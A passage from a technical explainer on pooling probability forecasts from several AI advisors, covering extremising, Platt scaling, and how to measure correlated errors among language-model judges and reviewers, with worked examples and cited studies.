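| Average of two, independent evidence | 0.131 | 0.118 |
| Average of two, same evidence | 0.160 | 0.180 |
| Corrected average, independent evidence | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| Corrected average, same evidence | 0.160 | 0.160 |

When the evidence is independent, the overconfident advisors are individually worse, but their average is better. Their boldness moves the average in the direction the evidence supports, whereas bolder members didn't help the panels in the previous section because the average stayed at 60%. The advantage disappears once the engineer corrects the average, reading 80% as 94% when the evidence is independent and 94% as 80% when it is shared.

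Statisticians call a plain or weighted average of probabilities a linear pool. A log-odds pool averages the log odds instead and converts the result back into a probability. The two pools match when every advisor gives the same probability and usually differ otherwise. Suppose independent evidence justifies 80% for one advisor and 60% for another, so that the right combined probability is 86%. If both advisors double their log odds, they report 94% and 69%. The log-odds pool of those reports is exactly the right answer, while the linear pool is 82%.

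Doubling every advisor's log-odds and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then doubling. Doubling the average is a form of extremising, which means moving a pooled probability away from 50% because averaging has made it too cautious. Overconfidence therefore helps an overseer who only averages advisors with independent evidence. An overseer who can extremise gets the same benefit from calibrated advisors and can still use their individual figures. That overseer can also choose how far to extremise for each panel, whereas the advisors' overconfidence might be the right amount for only some panels.

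Sometimes a plain average is right. Tammet and colleagues give the example of an ambiguous question about "Cambridge", which might mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance for the other, and both readings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true. The two figures describe alternative cases, so they do not reinforce each other. The engineer should also average if one advisor judged the change on the old database, another judged it on the new one, and nobody knew which the bank would be running.

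### Why the average is too cautious

The shortfall in the example illustrates a general result. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness, meaning it stays too close to the base rate. They recommend passing the average through a flexible curve fitted to past outcomes, and demonstrate the method on forecasts of rain and snow.

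Satopää and Ungar (2015) explain the underconfidence in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*. A calibrated forecaster with no information always states the base rate. One with more information can tell cases apart, so its forecasts vary more from case to case. A pooled forecast that used everyone's information would therefore vary at least as much as the most variable member's, but an average never varies more than that member's and almost always varies less. Satopää and Ungar add that the median has the same weakness. If several forecasters say 90% on different evidence, the median and the mean are both 90%, although the combined evidence supports a higher figure.

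Random error also pulls averaged forecasts toward the middle. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives this as one reason to extremise, and forecasters' partly independent information as the other. Probabilities cannot go beyond 0 or 1, so errors near either end of the scale can move an average further toward the middle than away from it. Suppose the evidence justifies 95%, and two advisors misjudge the log odds by 2 in opposite directions. They report 72% and 99%, which average 86%, but averaging their log odds gives 95%. Averaging log odds can therefore undo this kind of compression without any extremising, but it cannot add the extra confidence that independent evidence warrants.

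How much confidence to add depends on whether advisors differ because they have different information or because they make random errors. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, argue that differences in information often matter more in human forecasts, and they model forecasters whose information partly overlaps.

Wu and Gales prove a related result about accuracy, meaning how often the answer a forecaster considers most likely is right. They use a weak form of calibration, global top-label calibration, which requires only that a forecaster's average confidence in those answers equal the share that are right. If every member of a panel and their averaged forecast meet this condition, the averaged forecast is no more accurate than the members are on average.

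The panel's confidence in its chosen answer is the average of the probabilities that its members give that answer. No member gives that answer a higher probability than its own favourite, so the panel's average confidence across questions cannot exceed the members' average confidence in their favourites. If confidence matches accuracy for the panel and for each member, the panel therefore cannot be more accurate than its members are on average.

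A panel of calibrated advisors can still be more accurate than its members. Take three advisors with independent evidence who always say 80% or 20% and are each right 80% of the time. Their averaged forecast is on the right side of 50% in 89.6% of cases. But its average confidence is only 70.4%, so it does not meet the proposition's condition that the averaged forecast be calibrated. Any average that beats calibrated members on accuracy must be underconfident. Once the engineer recalibrates it, it is no longer a plain average, and the limit does not apply. The proposition also covers only how often the preferred answer is right, so a panel may improve its Brier score even when its accuracy stays the same. Wu and Gales say that theory has not settled whether members should be calibrated.

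The same paper also tests the question on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, using a group of neural networks for each of four designs. For the simplest design, the group's expected calibration error was 11.6 percentage points without correction, 3.2 points when each member was corrected before averaging, and 2.2 points when only the average was corrected. For the other three designs, correcting only the average was better than correcting each member by at most a quarter of a point. Neither method changed the groups' accuracy much. So the average needs a correction of its own, but correcting the members first did little harm here.

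### How far to extremise

The right amount of extremising depends on how much of their evidence the advisors share. Suppose again that the prior is 50%, and that all k advisors are calibrated and equally well informed. Suppose also that their log odds follow bell curves of equal width among faulty changes and among sound ones, with a correlation of ρ between any two advisors within each group. Bayes' rule then gives

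combined log odds = average log odds × k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The multiplier has the same form as the effective number of advisors in the previous section, but here ρ is the correlation between the advisors' evidence given the outcome. For two advisors, the multiplier is 2 if their evidence is independent and 1 if it is identical, as in the opening example. If the advisors overstate their log odds by some factor, the engineer must divide the multiplier by that factor. The table shows the results for five advisors.

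| Correlation of evidence | Multiplier for calibrated advisors | Right answer when all five say 80% | Multiplier for advisors who double their log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 99.9% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 99.3% | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 95.9% | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 88.5% | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 80.0% | 0.5 |

A multiplier below 1 pulls the average back toward 50%. If advisors double their log odds and their evidence is nearly independent, their average is still too cautious. At a correlation of about 0.4 the average is right, and above that it is overconfident. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes, which suggests a multiplier closer to 2 than to 9 if the judges were calibrated.

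An overseer who ignores shared errors can end up far too confident. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), a statistical model learned how much weight to give each of several language models without being shown which of their answers were correct. This raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. But the language models agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and the combined answer had an average confidence of 99.1% although it was right only 76.9% of the time. Its probability needed recalibration before it could be used.

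The right combined forecast also depends on the kind of uncertainty. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) considers forecasters who learn about an unknown rate, such as how often borrowers default, from separate samples. Suppose two forecasters start with no view about the rate, and each sees two borrowers default. Each then gives the next borrower a 75% chance of defaulting. Someone who had seen all four defaults would say 83%. If the two forecasts of 75% had instead come from independent evidence about a single case that started at even odds, the right answer would be 90%. If both forecasters had seen the same two borrowers, the right answer would be 75%.

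### Extremise away from the base rate

Extremising should push the average forecast away from the base rate. The examples so far mostly had a prior of 50%, where this means pushing toward 0 or 1, but Satopää and Ungar show that this doesn't hold for other base rates. In a region where it rains on 20% of days, an average forecast of 30% means that the forecasters see signs of rain. Extremising should raise it further, but a formula that pushes away from 50% lowers it.

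The exact rule for independent evidence follows from the fact that every advisor's odds already include the prior. The overseer multiplies the advisors' odds together, then removes the surplus copies of the prior:

combined odds = product of the advisors' odds × ((1 − π)/π)^(k − 1)

Here π is the base rate. If the base rate is 20%, two calibrated forecasts of 30% combine to 42%. Doubling their average log odds instead gives 16%.

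The engineer's varied panel shows how much the combined probability can depend on the base rate. Suppose that recalibration turns its four reports of 5% into 20% and its lone 95% into 80%, and that the advisors' evidence is independent. If half of all changes are faulty, the combined probability of a fault is 1.5%. If 30% are faulty, it is 32%, and if 25% are faulty, it is 56%. At a base rate of 25%, each report of 20% is only weak evidence against a fault, while the lone 80% is strong evidence for one. The recalibrated figures average 32% whatever the base rate.

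Sometimes the right answer is closer to the base rate than the advisors' average is, or on the opposite side of the base rate from the average. Suppose the base rate is 20% and two advisors with independent evidence say 50% and 5%. Their average is 27.5%, but the rule above gives 17%, because 5% is further below the base rate in log odds than 50% is above it. Lichtendahl and colleagues call this adjustment anti-extremising. In the published version of their paper, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, their method anti-extremised between 18% and 73% of forecasts, depending on the data set, and it did this much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. An overseer should therefore be wary of any fixed multiplier when advisors disagree about whether a case is riskier than usual.

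### When overconfident members have helped

Research on weather forecasting offers the clearest case for overconfident members. Forecasters run a weather model many times from slightly different starting points and use the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. A model is overconfident if this spread is too narrow. In *Can multi-model combination really enhance the prediction skill of probabilistic ensemble forecasts?*, Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2008) generated artificial forecasts with chosen levels of skill and overconfidence. They found that a combination that included weaker models could beat the best model only if the individual models were overconfident.

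Combining the models widened the spread and reduced the average error, so even a poor model could improve the result. Widening a single model's spread did not seem to help as much. Seasonal temperature forecasts from real models showed the same pattern. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) give a general reason in *Combining Predictive Distributions*. Linear pooling tends to make a forecast more spread out, which helps when the members' forecasts are too narrow.

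The "only if" does not hold everywhere. Averaging can reduce overconfidence, but it can also improve on calibrated advisors if they know different things. In the opening example, two calibrated advisors with independent evidence each scored 0.160 alone, while their average scored 0.131. Weigel and Bowler (2009), in a comment on the weather study, tried two improved versions of its simulation. Combining well-calibrated models could improve forecasts in the first version but not in the second. They suggest that the first may suit forecasts for the coming days and the second seasonal forecasts.

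Random forests are another successful example of combining overconfident forecasters. Each decision tree overfits its training sample and makes overconfident predictions, but the forest averages hundreds of trees. *Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts* finds that averaging alone does not produce a calibrated forecast. The average forecast's ranges for an uncertain quantity contain the true value too often, while the median forecast's ranges contain it too rarely. Trimming, or discarding some forecasts before averaging the rest, significantly improved the forests' accuracy on several data sets.

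Which forecasts to discard before averaging depends on the panel. According to *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, an average becomes more underconfident as the forecasters' views diverge, and dropping the highest and lowest forecasts corrects this. If the forecasters are overconfident and have similar views, their average stays overconfident, and dropping the middle forecasts works better. Both methods could beat the plain average on US and European surveys of professional forecasters.

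Trimming is risky for a small panel whose members the engineer hired for their differences. Dropping the highest and lowest of the varied panel's five figures removes the objection and leaves three reports of 5%. Dropping the middle three leaves 5% and 95%, which average 50%. An ensemble of hundreds of trees can safely lose a few outliers, but in a panel of five, the outlier may be the only advisor who noticed the fault.

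### Corrections that worked for AI forecasters

Language models can be overconfident or too cautious. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie et al., 2025) describes a system that has a language model research the same question several times, combines the forecasts and adjusts the result. The researchers found the model too cautious. When asked whether a swimming record that had stood for 14 years would survive another month, it calculated that the record had about a 0.13% chance of falling in any given week, but still lowered its estimate from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns.

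Their main correction is Platt scaling. In the simple form they use, it multiplies a forecast's log odds by a constant, a. If the original forecast is p, the new one is

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Alur and colleagues show that extremising a log-odds pool is the same as applying Platt scaling to a particular kind of average. They used √3, or about 1.73, as the constant for both methods. On one set of questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world forecasting questions, a single forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182 and the plain average of ten forecasts scored 0.1140. Log-odds extremising lowered the score to 0.1085 and Platt scaling to 0.1076, so either adjustment improved it somewhat more than averaging had.

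Alur and colleagues give 0.1076 as the score of the average after Platt scaling, but they report the same score for their complete system, in which a supervisor agent first tries to resolve disagreements. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the supervisor. Log-odds extremising works directly on the individual forecasts, so its result does not have this problem.

The choice of √3 comes from a theoretical paper by Neyman and Roughgarden, *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021). They ask how well an overseer can do when an adversary chooses what each expert knows. Without restrictions on that choice, no formula can guarantee anything useful. Suppose two coins are tossed, each of two experts sees a different toss, and the question is whether the tosses match. Both experts will honestly say 50%, although together they know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume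 that each further expert's information helps less the more the overseer already knows. Under this assumption, averaging the experts' forecasts does substantially better than trusting a random expert, and moving the average away from the prior by a constant factor improves the guarantee further.

The AIA Forecaster also uses √3 but multiplies the log odds by it, which moves forecasts away from 50% rather than away from a known prior. So the guarantee does not apply, and √3 is better understood as a moderate default that needs no fitting. By the formula for shared evidence, it would suit a calibrated panel equivalent to about 1.7 independent advisors. If the engineer knows the base rate, full Platt scaling can include it by adding (1 − a) times the log odds of the base rate. With a base rate of 20% and a = √3, this raises an average forecast of 30% to 39%, whereas scaling without the added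 term lowers it to 19%.

Extremising makes a forecast worse when it is on the wrong side of 50%. A constant of √3 turns 60% into 67% and 40% into 33%. If the event happens, the first forecast's squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.11, but the second's rises from 0.36 to 0.45. Because the rise is larger than the fall, moving 60% to 67% lowers the average error only if such events happen more than about 63% of the time. Alur and colleagues saw the largest gains on forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%, where there was room to move and the forecasts were usually on the right side of 50%. The same correction would have made the model that tried to settle open conjectures even more overconfident.

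The overseer can also fit the constant to past outcomes. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cautions that this adds a parameter an analyst can adjust. In Alur and colleagues' results, the benefit depended on the data used for fitting. Platt scaling fitted to the same set of questions, excluding each question it was tested on, scored 0.1071, slightly better than using √3. Fitted to an older benchmark, it scored 0.1104, worse than using √3 but still better than no correction. A correction fitted to routine changes may likewise work poorly on unusual ones.

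With enough relevant outcomes, learning the weights and the correction together can do better than a fixed rule. Peng and colleagues sorted 70 language-model forecasters from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions in common. They used about half of each group's questions to fit a rule for every pair in which each forecaster was weaker than the group's best, and tested the 1,121 pairs on the rest.

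| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the best forecaster | Pairs that did at least as well as both members |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6% | 66% |
| Average of log odds | 5% | 61% |
| Learned linear pool | 28% | 96% |
| Learned log-odds pool | 7% | 91% |

Peng and colleagues' linear pool did better than their log-odds pool, although log odds should in theory work better for independent evidence. This is possibly because neither formula had an added constant. Without one, a log-odds pool can only move forecasts toward or away from 50%, while a linear pool whose weights need not add up to 1 can scale all the probabilities down, which helps if most of the events do not happen. Peng and colleagues also report that recalibrating individual forecasters could not generally explain the gains, so the pairs contained complementary information. But they identified the weaker forecasters from their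 scores on the test questions, so although the results show that good pairs existed, an overseer would still have to find them in advance.

### Choosing where to correct

If all the advisors are equally overconfident, a single correction to the pooled answer is enough, because it can account for both the overconfidence and any shared evidence. A single correction fails when some advisors are much more overconfident than others. Suppose one calibrated advisor says 80%. A second has independent evidence that justifies only 30%, but it overstates its log odds by a factor of four and says 3%. With an even prior, the right answer is 63%. The linear pool gives 42% and the log-odds pool gives 27%, and extremising either result moves it further from 63%. Tammet and colleagues show that the engineer should divide each advisor's log odds by that advisor's own distortion before combining them.

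An engineer with several hundred past outcomes can calibrate both the advisors and the combined answer, first by making a simple correction to each advisor and then by fitting another to the combined answer on cases held back from the first step. With fewer outcomes, a single correction to the combined answer is easier to estimate. With no past outcomes, a plain average is safer than one scaled by a large multiplier when the advisors may share most of their evidence.

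How much this matters depends on the decision. Tammet and colleagues prove that for any two reports, a plain average, an average of log odds and a product of odds all fall on the same side of 50%. An engineer who rejected only changes that were more likely than not to be faulty would therefore make the same decision under all three rules, and a record of right and wrong decisions could not show which rule was best calibrated. But a bank might hold back any change to its refund code that has more than a 10% chance of a fault. Suppose two calibrated advisors with an even prior both report 20%. If their evidence is independent, the right figure is about 6%, and the engineer should approve the change. If they relied on the same evidence, the right figure is still 20%, and the engineer should hold the change back.

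## Measuring whether AI advisors make the same mistakes

The error of an averaged panel and the right amount of extremising both depend on how strongly the advisors' errors are correlated. The engineer can measure that correlation on past changes with known outcomes, but can't infer it from the developers' names or from how differently the advisors write.

### From past cases to an effective number

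The test cases should resemble those the panel will judge and be recent enough that no advisor saw the outcomes during training. Each advisor judges every case without seeing the others' answers. The engineer records a 1 for each wrong verdict and a 0 for each right one.

To compare two advisors, the engineer needs the share of cases that each got wrong, p₁ and p₂, and the share that both got wrong, p₁₂. Their error correlation is

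ρ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two advisors each misjudge 100 of 500 past changes, and 50 of their mistakes fall on the same changes. Unrelated errors would overlap on about 20. The correlation between their errors is (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.375.

The engineer repeats this for every pair, averages the results and puts the average into the formula for the effective number of advisors, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Nine advisors form 36 pairs, and if the average correlation is 0.391, the effective number is

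9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

The share of the nine advisors who err then varies from case to case about as much as it would with two independent advisors. Five advisors with the same average correlation have an effective number of 1.95, so adding the other four raises the effective number by less than 0.25.

The engineer should also look at individual pairs. When two advisors have different error rates, their correlation can't reach 1, even if one makes every mistake the other makes. If one misjudges 5% of changes, and another misjudges the same 5% plus a further 15%, the correlation is only 0.46. Gorbett and colleagues use a more direct measure, the share of the better advisor's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing. It is zero in this example, and one half for the two advisors who share 50 of their 100 mistakes.

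### Nine judges worth two votes

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli used nine language models from seven families as judges on three tests of 1,000 items each. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges determined whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli also ran the judges on RewardBench, where they picked the better of two AI responses.

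| Test | Average correlation | Effective number | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The majority beat the best judge only on MNLI, and chance could easily explain the margin. The last column comes from a simulation in which each judge kept its own pattern of mistakes but made them independently of the others.

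Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it seemed. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 items, and 90.9% of those answers were right. If the judges' errors had been independent, nearly all of those answers would have been right. An engineer who accepted every unanimous verdict would have accepted 29 wrong answers.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, except for one unstable method that recovered 21% on RewardBench but made results on AlphaNLI worse.

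Kohli estimates that human panels have an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same three tests. This comparison is rough because Kohli drew ten labels at random for each item, as if from ten interchangeable people, so the estimate ignores any lasting habits that particular people share. The same pool of human labels also defined the correct answers.

The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024, and all seven developers have since released stronger models. An overseer can reuse Kohli's method, but a new panel may have a different correlation.

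### Choosing the same wrong answer

When a question has more than two possible answers, advisors can be wrong in different ways, which is less dangerous because the overseer sees them disagree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, against 13% at random.

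More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average shared about 5.5 percentage points more of its wrong answers with a typical model, and the effect was stronger when both models were accurate. On the Hugging Face questions, having the same developer and having the same underlying architecture were each associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers.

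The random baseline probably makes the models look more alike than they are. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and good models may choose those more often. Two people who had never met might also choose the same plausible wrong answer.

Goel and colleagues built a measure that also uses the models' probabilities, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

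CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each picked its answer at random using its stated probabilities. Expected agreement is that chance for two unrelated models that put the same average probability on the correct answer and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. The score is 0 for unrelated models.

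The measure reaches 1 only if both models always put all their probability on the same answer. Suppose two advisors are identical copies, calibrated, and answer every yes-or-no question with 80% or 20%. On average, each puts 68% on the correct answer, so their expected agreement is 0.68² + 0.32², or 0.565. Their observed agreement is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. They therefore score only 0.26, even though the second copy adds no information. An overseer who uses this measure on cautious advisors should compare each pair's score with the score an advisor gets when paired with itself.

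Goel and colleagues used it to test whether AI judges favor models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from other models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. These models are now old, but any judge that relies on its own knowledge, old or new, will accept mistakes it would have made itself.

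An AI agent wrote the refund code, and a reviewer that tends to make the same mistakes as the agent may approve them. The engineer should therefore also ask the agent to judge past changes and measure how strongly its errors correlate with each reviewer's.

### Forecasts, rubrics and trading calls

Later studies have measured shared errors on other tasks. Their correlations are not directly comparable, because each study defines an error differently.

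*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked three old models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. All three models overestimated how often events would happen. Their Brier scores were between 0.161 and 0.183, worse than the human community's 0.084.

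By the formula, a correlation of 0.77 makes three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. This is too pessimistic because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. When an event happens, every forecast below 100% is too low, and when it doesn't, every forecast above 0% is too high. Two calibrated advisors with independent evidence who always say 80% or 20% have a correlation of 0.64 on this measure, even though one being wrong doesn't make the other more likely to be wrong. An overseer can avoid this by calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not, which gives zero for these two advisors. The extremising formula also requires the correlation to be calculated this way, using log odds.

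Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested more recent models. They compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, but the language models often made the same mistakes. On the 84 errors about which Jev was most confident, 12 from each of seven sets of graded work, the language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch calculated that independent errors would have given 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and the same correct label. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

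That baseline is better than assuming random guesses because it accounts for a model's general tendency to mark too low. But in the sets with several human graders, the graders had disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible answers.

The highest correlation comes from Zhang's trading calls, where Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had an error correlation of 0.96 and an effective number of 1.03. Only 177 sets of three calls had a known result. The models nearly always all recommended buying, so they were right or wrong together depending on whether the stock rose. The correlation therefore reflects this shared habit, and is weak evidence of whether the models would miss the same warning signs if they were more selective. A panel of code reviewers who approve nearly everything would produce the same pattern, so the engineer should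 first check how often each advisor objects.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for Claude and Gemini, which had the smallest deviations over 62 tasks and a correlation of only 0.12 between those deviations. Eight other models formed a cluster with an average correlation of 0.90. In Kohli's study, by contrast, Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair, at 0.60. The two studies used different tasks and model versions, and when two models both deviate little, the deviations left to compare may be mostly random. These conflicting results are a good reason to measure the correlation on one's own task.

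### What pairwise correlations leave out

Pairwise correlations determine the variance of an average, but not how often a majority is wrong or how often all the advisors fail together. The table shows two panels of three advisors, each tested on 100 changes.

| Changes misjudged by | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Each advisor | 20 | 20 |
| Both members of each pair | 5 | 5 |
| All three advisors | 5 | 0 |
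| A majority | 5 | 15 |

In panel A, all the advisors misjudge the same five changes, and their other mistakes never overlap. In panel B, each pair of advisors shares mistakes on a different five changes. Panel B's majority is wrong three times as often, although every pair in both panels has a correlation of 0.06. But at least one member of panel B is always right. An engineer should therefore prefer panel A when counting votes and panel B when investigating every objection.

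Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations do not determine how often three or more models all fail on the same question. This rate limits the accuracy of any panel that must choose one of its members' answers. If all the models are wrong on the same 5% of questions, no vote or selection rule can be right more than 95% of the time.

Chen measured the rate on models that included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

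| Task | Models | Questions | Average correlation | Questions that every model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 0.53 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 0.27 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0.25 | 0 |

The programming and science tests had nearly the same average correlation but different rates of joint failure. Part of the gap may come from the number of models, since 52 models are less likely to all fail together than 18. On the mathematics test, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 AI models would fail on 2.1% of questions, less than half the actual rate.

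Question format also matters. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the science questions, all the models got the same 10 wrong (12.7%). With options to choose from, at least one model will usually pick the right answer, possibly by guessing. An overseer whose advisors will write free-form reviews should therefore not rely on correlations from multiple-choice tests.

### Hard cases and faulty labels

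In the earlier example of ordinary and deceptive changes, the advisors' errors are correlated only because some changes are harder than others. Over the full mix, the correlation is 0.29, and five advisors have an effective number of 2.3. On ordinary changes alone, the same five have an effective number of 5.

The correlation over the full mix is the right one for predicting how the panel will perform on that mix. To find out whether advisors share mistakes beyond struggling with the same hard cases, the engineer has to group the changes by difficulty. Kohli sorted items into three groups by how much the human labellers disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors within each group, which preserves the effect of difficulty but removes any other link between the judges. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty for people explains little of the original correlation. Some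 items may still be hard for models but easy for people.

Two panels' error correlations are comparable only if both panels judged the same items. A few extreme items can also dominate a correlation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates by 15 models, where some answers were wrong by many powers of ten. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, but it fell to between 0.64 and 0.67 with measures that give extreme items less influence.

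Faulty labels are a more serious problem, because when a label is wrong, every advisor who gives the true answer appears to make the same mistake. Suppose advisors are right 90% of the time and make independent errors, but 5% of the recorded outcomes are wrong. Each advisor then seems to be wrong on 14% of cases, and any two advisors seem to be wrong together on 5%. Independent errors would overlap on only about 2%, so the apparent correlation is about 0.25, which makes nine independent advisors look equivalent to only three.

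The distortion grows as advisors improve. If they are right 98% of the time, the same faulty labels produce an apparent correlation of 0.69, because most of their recorded errors are mistakes in the answer key. This could explain part of the finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, but it is unlikely to explain shared errors in general. In the study of numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per item by only about 5%.

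When people have graded the cases on a scale, the way their average grades are rounded can change an advisor's measured error. In one set of essays that Rao and Callison-Burch used, nearly half of the average human grades fell halfway between two levels. The Decider seemed to mark the essays almost half a level too low when those grades were rounded up, but almost exactly right on average when they were rounded down.

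The engineer should therefore re-examine any change where most advisors disagreed with the label, along with a random sample of the rest. Checking only the disagreements would correct label errors that count against the advisors and leave the others in place. Whoever checks the labels should not see the advisors' answers.

When the outcomes of past changes are unknown, a method from Gorbett and colleagues can partly substitute for them. They give each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models accept both claims in the same pair, they share an error, and detecting it doesn't require knowing which claim is true. The engineer could ask each reviewer whether a change is free of serious faults and, on a separate occasion, whether it contains one.

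The share of pairs on which both models contradict themselves is a lower bound on how often they are both wrong. If two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one, the check detects only six of the ten shared errors. It works worst on consistent models, which can be wrong about the same claims without contradicting themselves, so a low result is no evidence that the advisors err independently.

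### Diversity scores and hindsight

Some measures of diversity mostly reflect how often the advisors are wrong. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, examined several, including the share of items that at least one of two models gets wrong. This share equals twice the models' average error rate minus the share that both get wrong, so weak models tend to score highly. Across three benchmarks, its correlation with the models' average error rate was between 0.97 and 0.99. An overseer who picked the panel with the highest score would mostly be picking the least accurate advisors.

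Low correlation can also be misleading by itself. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from their internal activations, pairs from different families had an average error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for same-family pairs. Yet the rate at which both models accepted a false claim was similar, at 8.9% for different-family pairs and 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method of reading the activations, the different-family pairs did slightly worse. The engineer should therefore report each pair's shared error rate alongside its correlation.

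Another remedy is to remove the effect of each model's general traits from a pair's diversity score. Tieman and Markou found that 59% of the variation in their score came from properties of single models, such as answer length and style. They estimate how much each model typically differs from all the others, subtract both models' values from the pair's score, and test whether the remainder still predicts fewer shared wrong answers.

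Donghwan Kim also counted how often a majority vote of three models beat the best of the three. This happened in 9.95% of trios on MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning), 4.68% on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), and 0.61% on MuSiQue (combining facts from several documents). In every trio, at least one of the other models correctly answered some question the best model got wrong. But the other two outvoted the best model's correct answers about three to four times as often as they corrected its wrong ones.

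These rates are somewhat unfair to the panels, because Kim identified the best member from the same items used to score the vote. Some of that member's lead is luck. If nine equally good advisors, each right 75% of the time, judge 200 cases, the top scorer will typically be right on 78% to 80% of them. When Kim instead chose the best member on half the items and tested it on the other half, majorities won more often:

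| Benchmark | Best member chosen in hindsight | Best member chosen on separate items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 9.95% | 16.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 4.68% | 12.8% |
| MuSiQue | 0.61% | 3.4% |

So hindsight made the panels look worse than they were, but they still usually lost to a single model chosen in advance. Kohli's best judges were also chosen in hindsight. With 1,000 items, luck could explain a point or two of their lead, but not the 6.5 points on SNLI.

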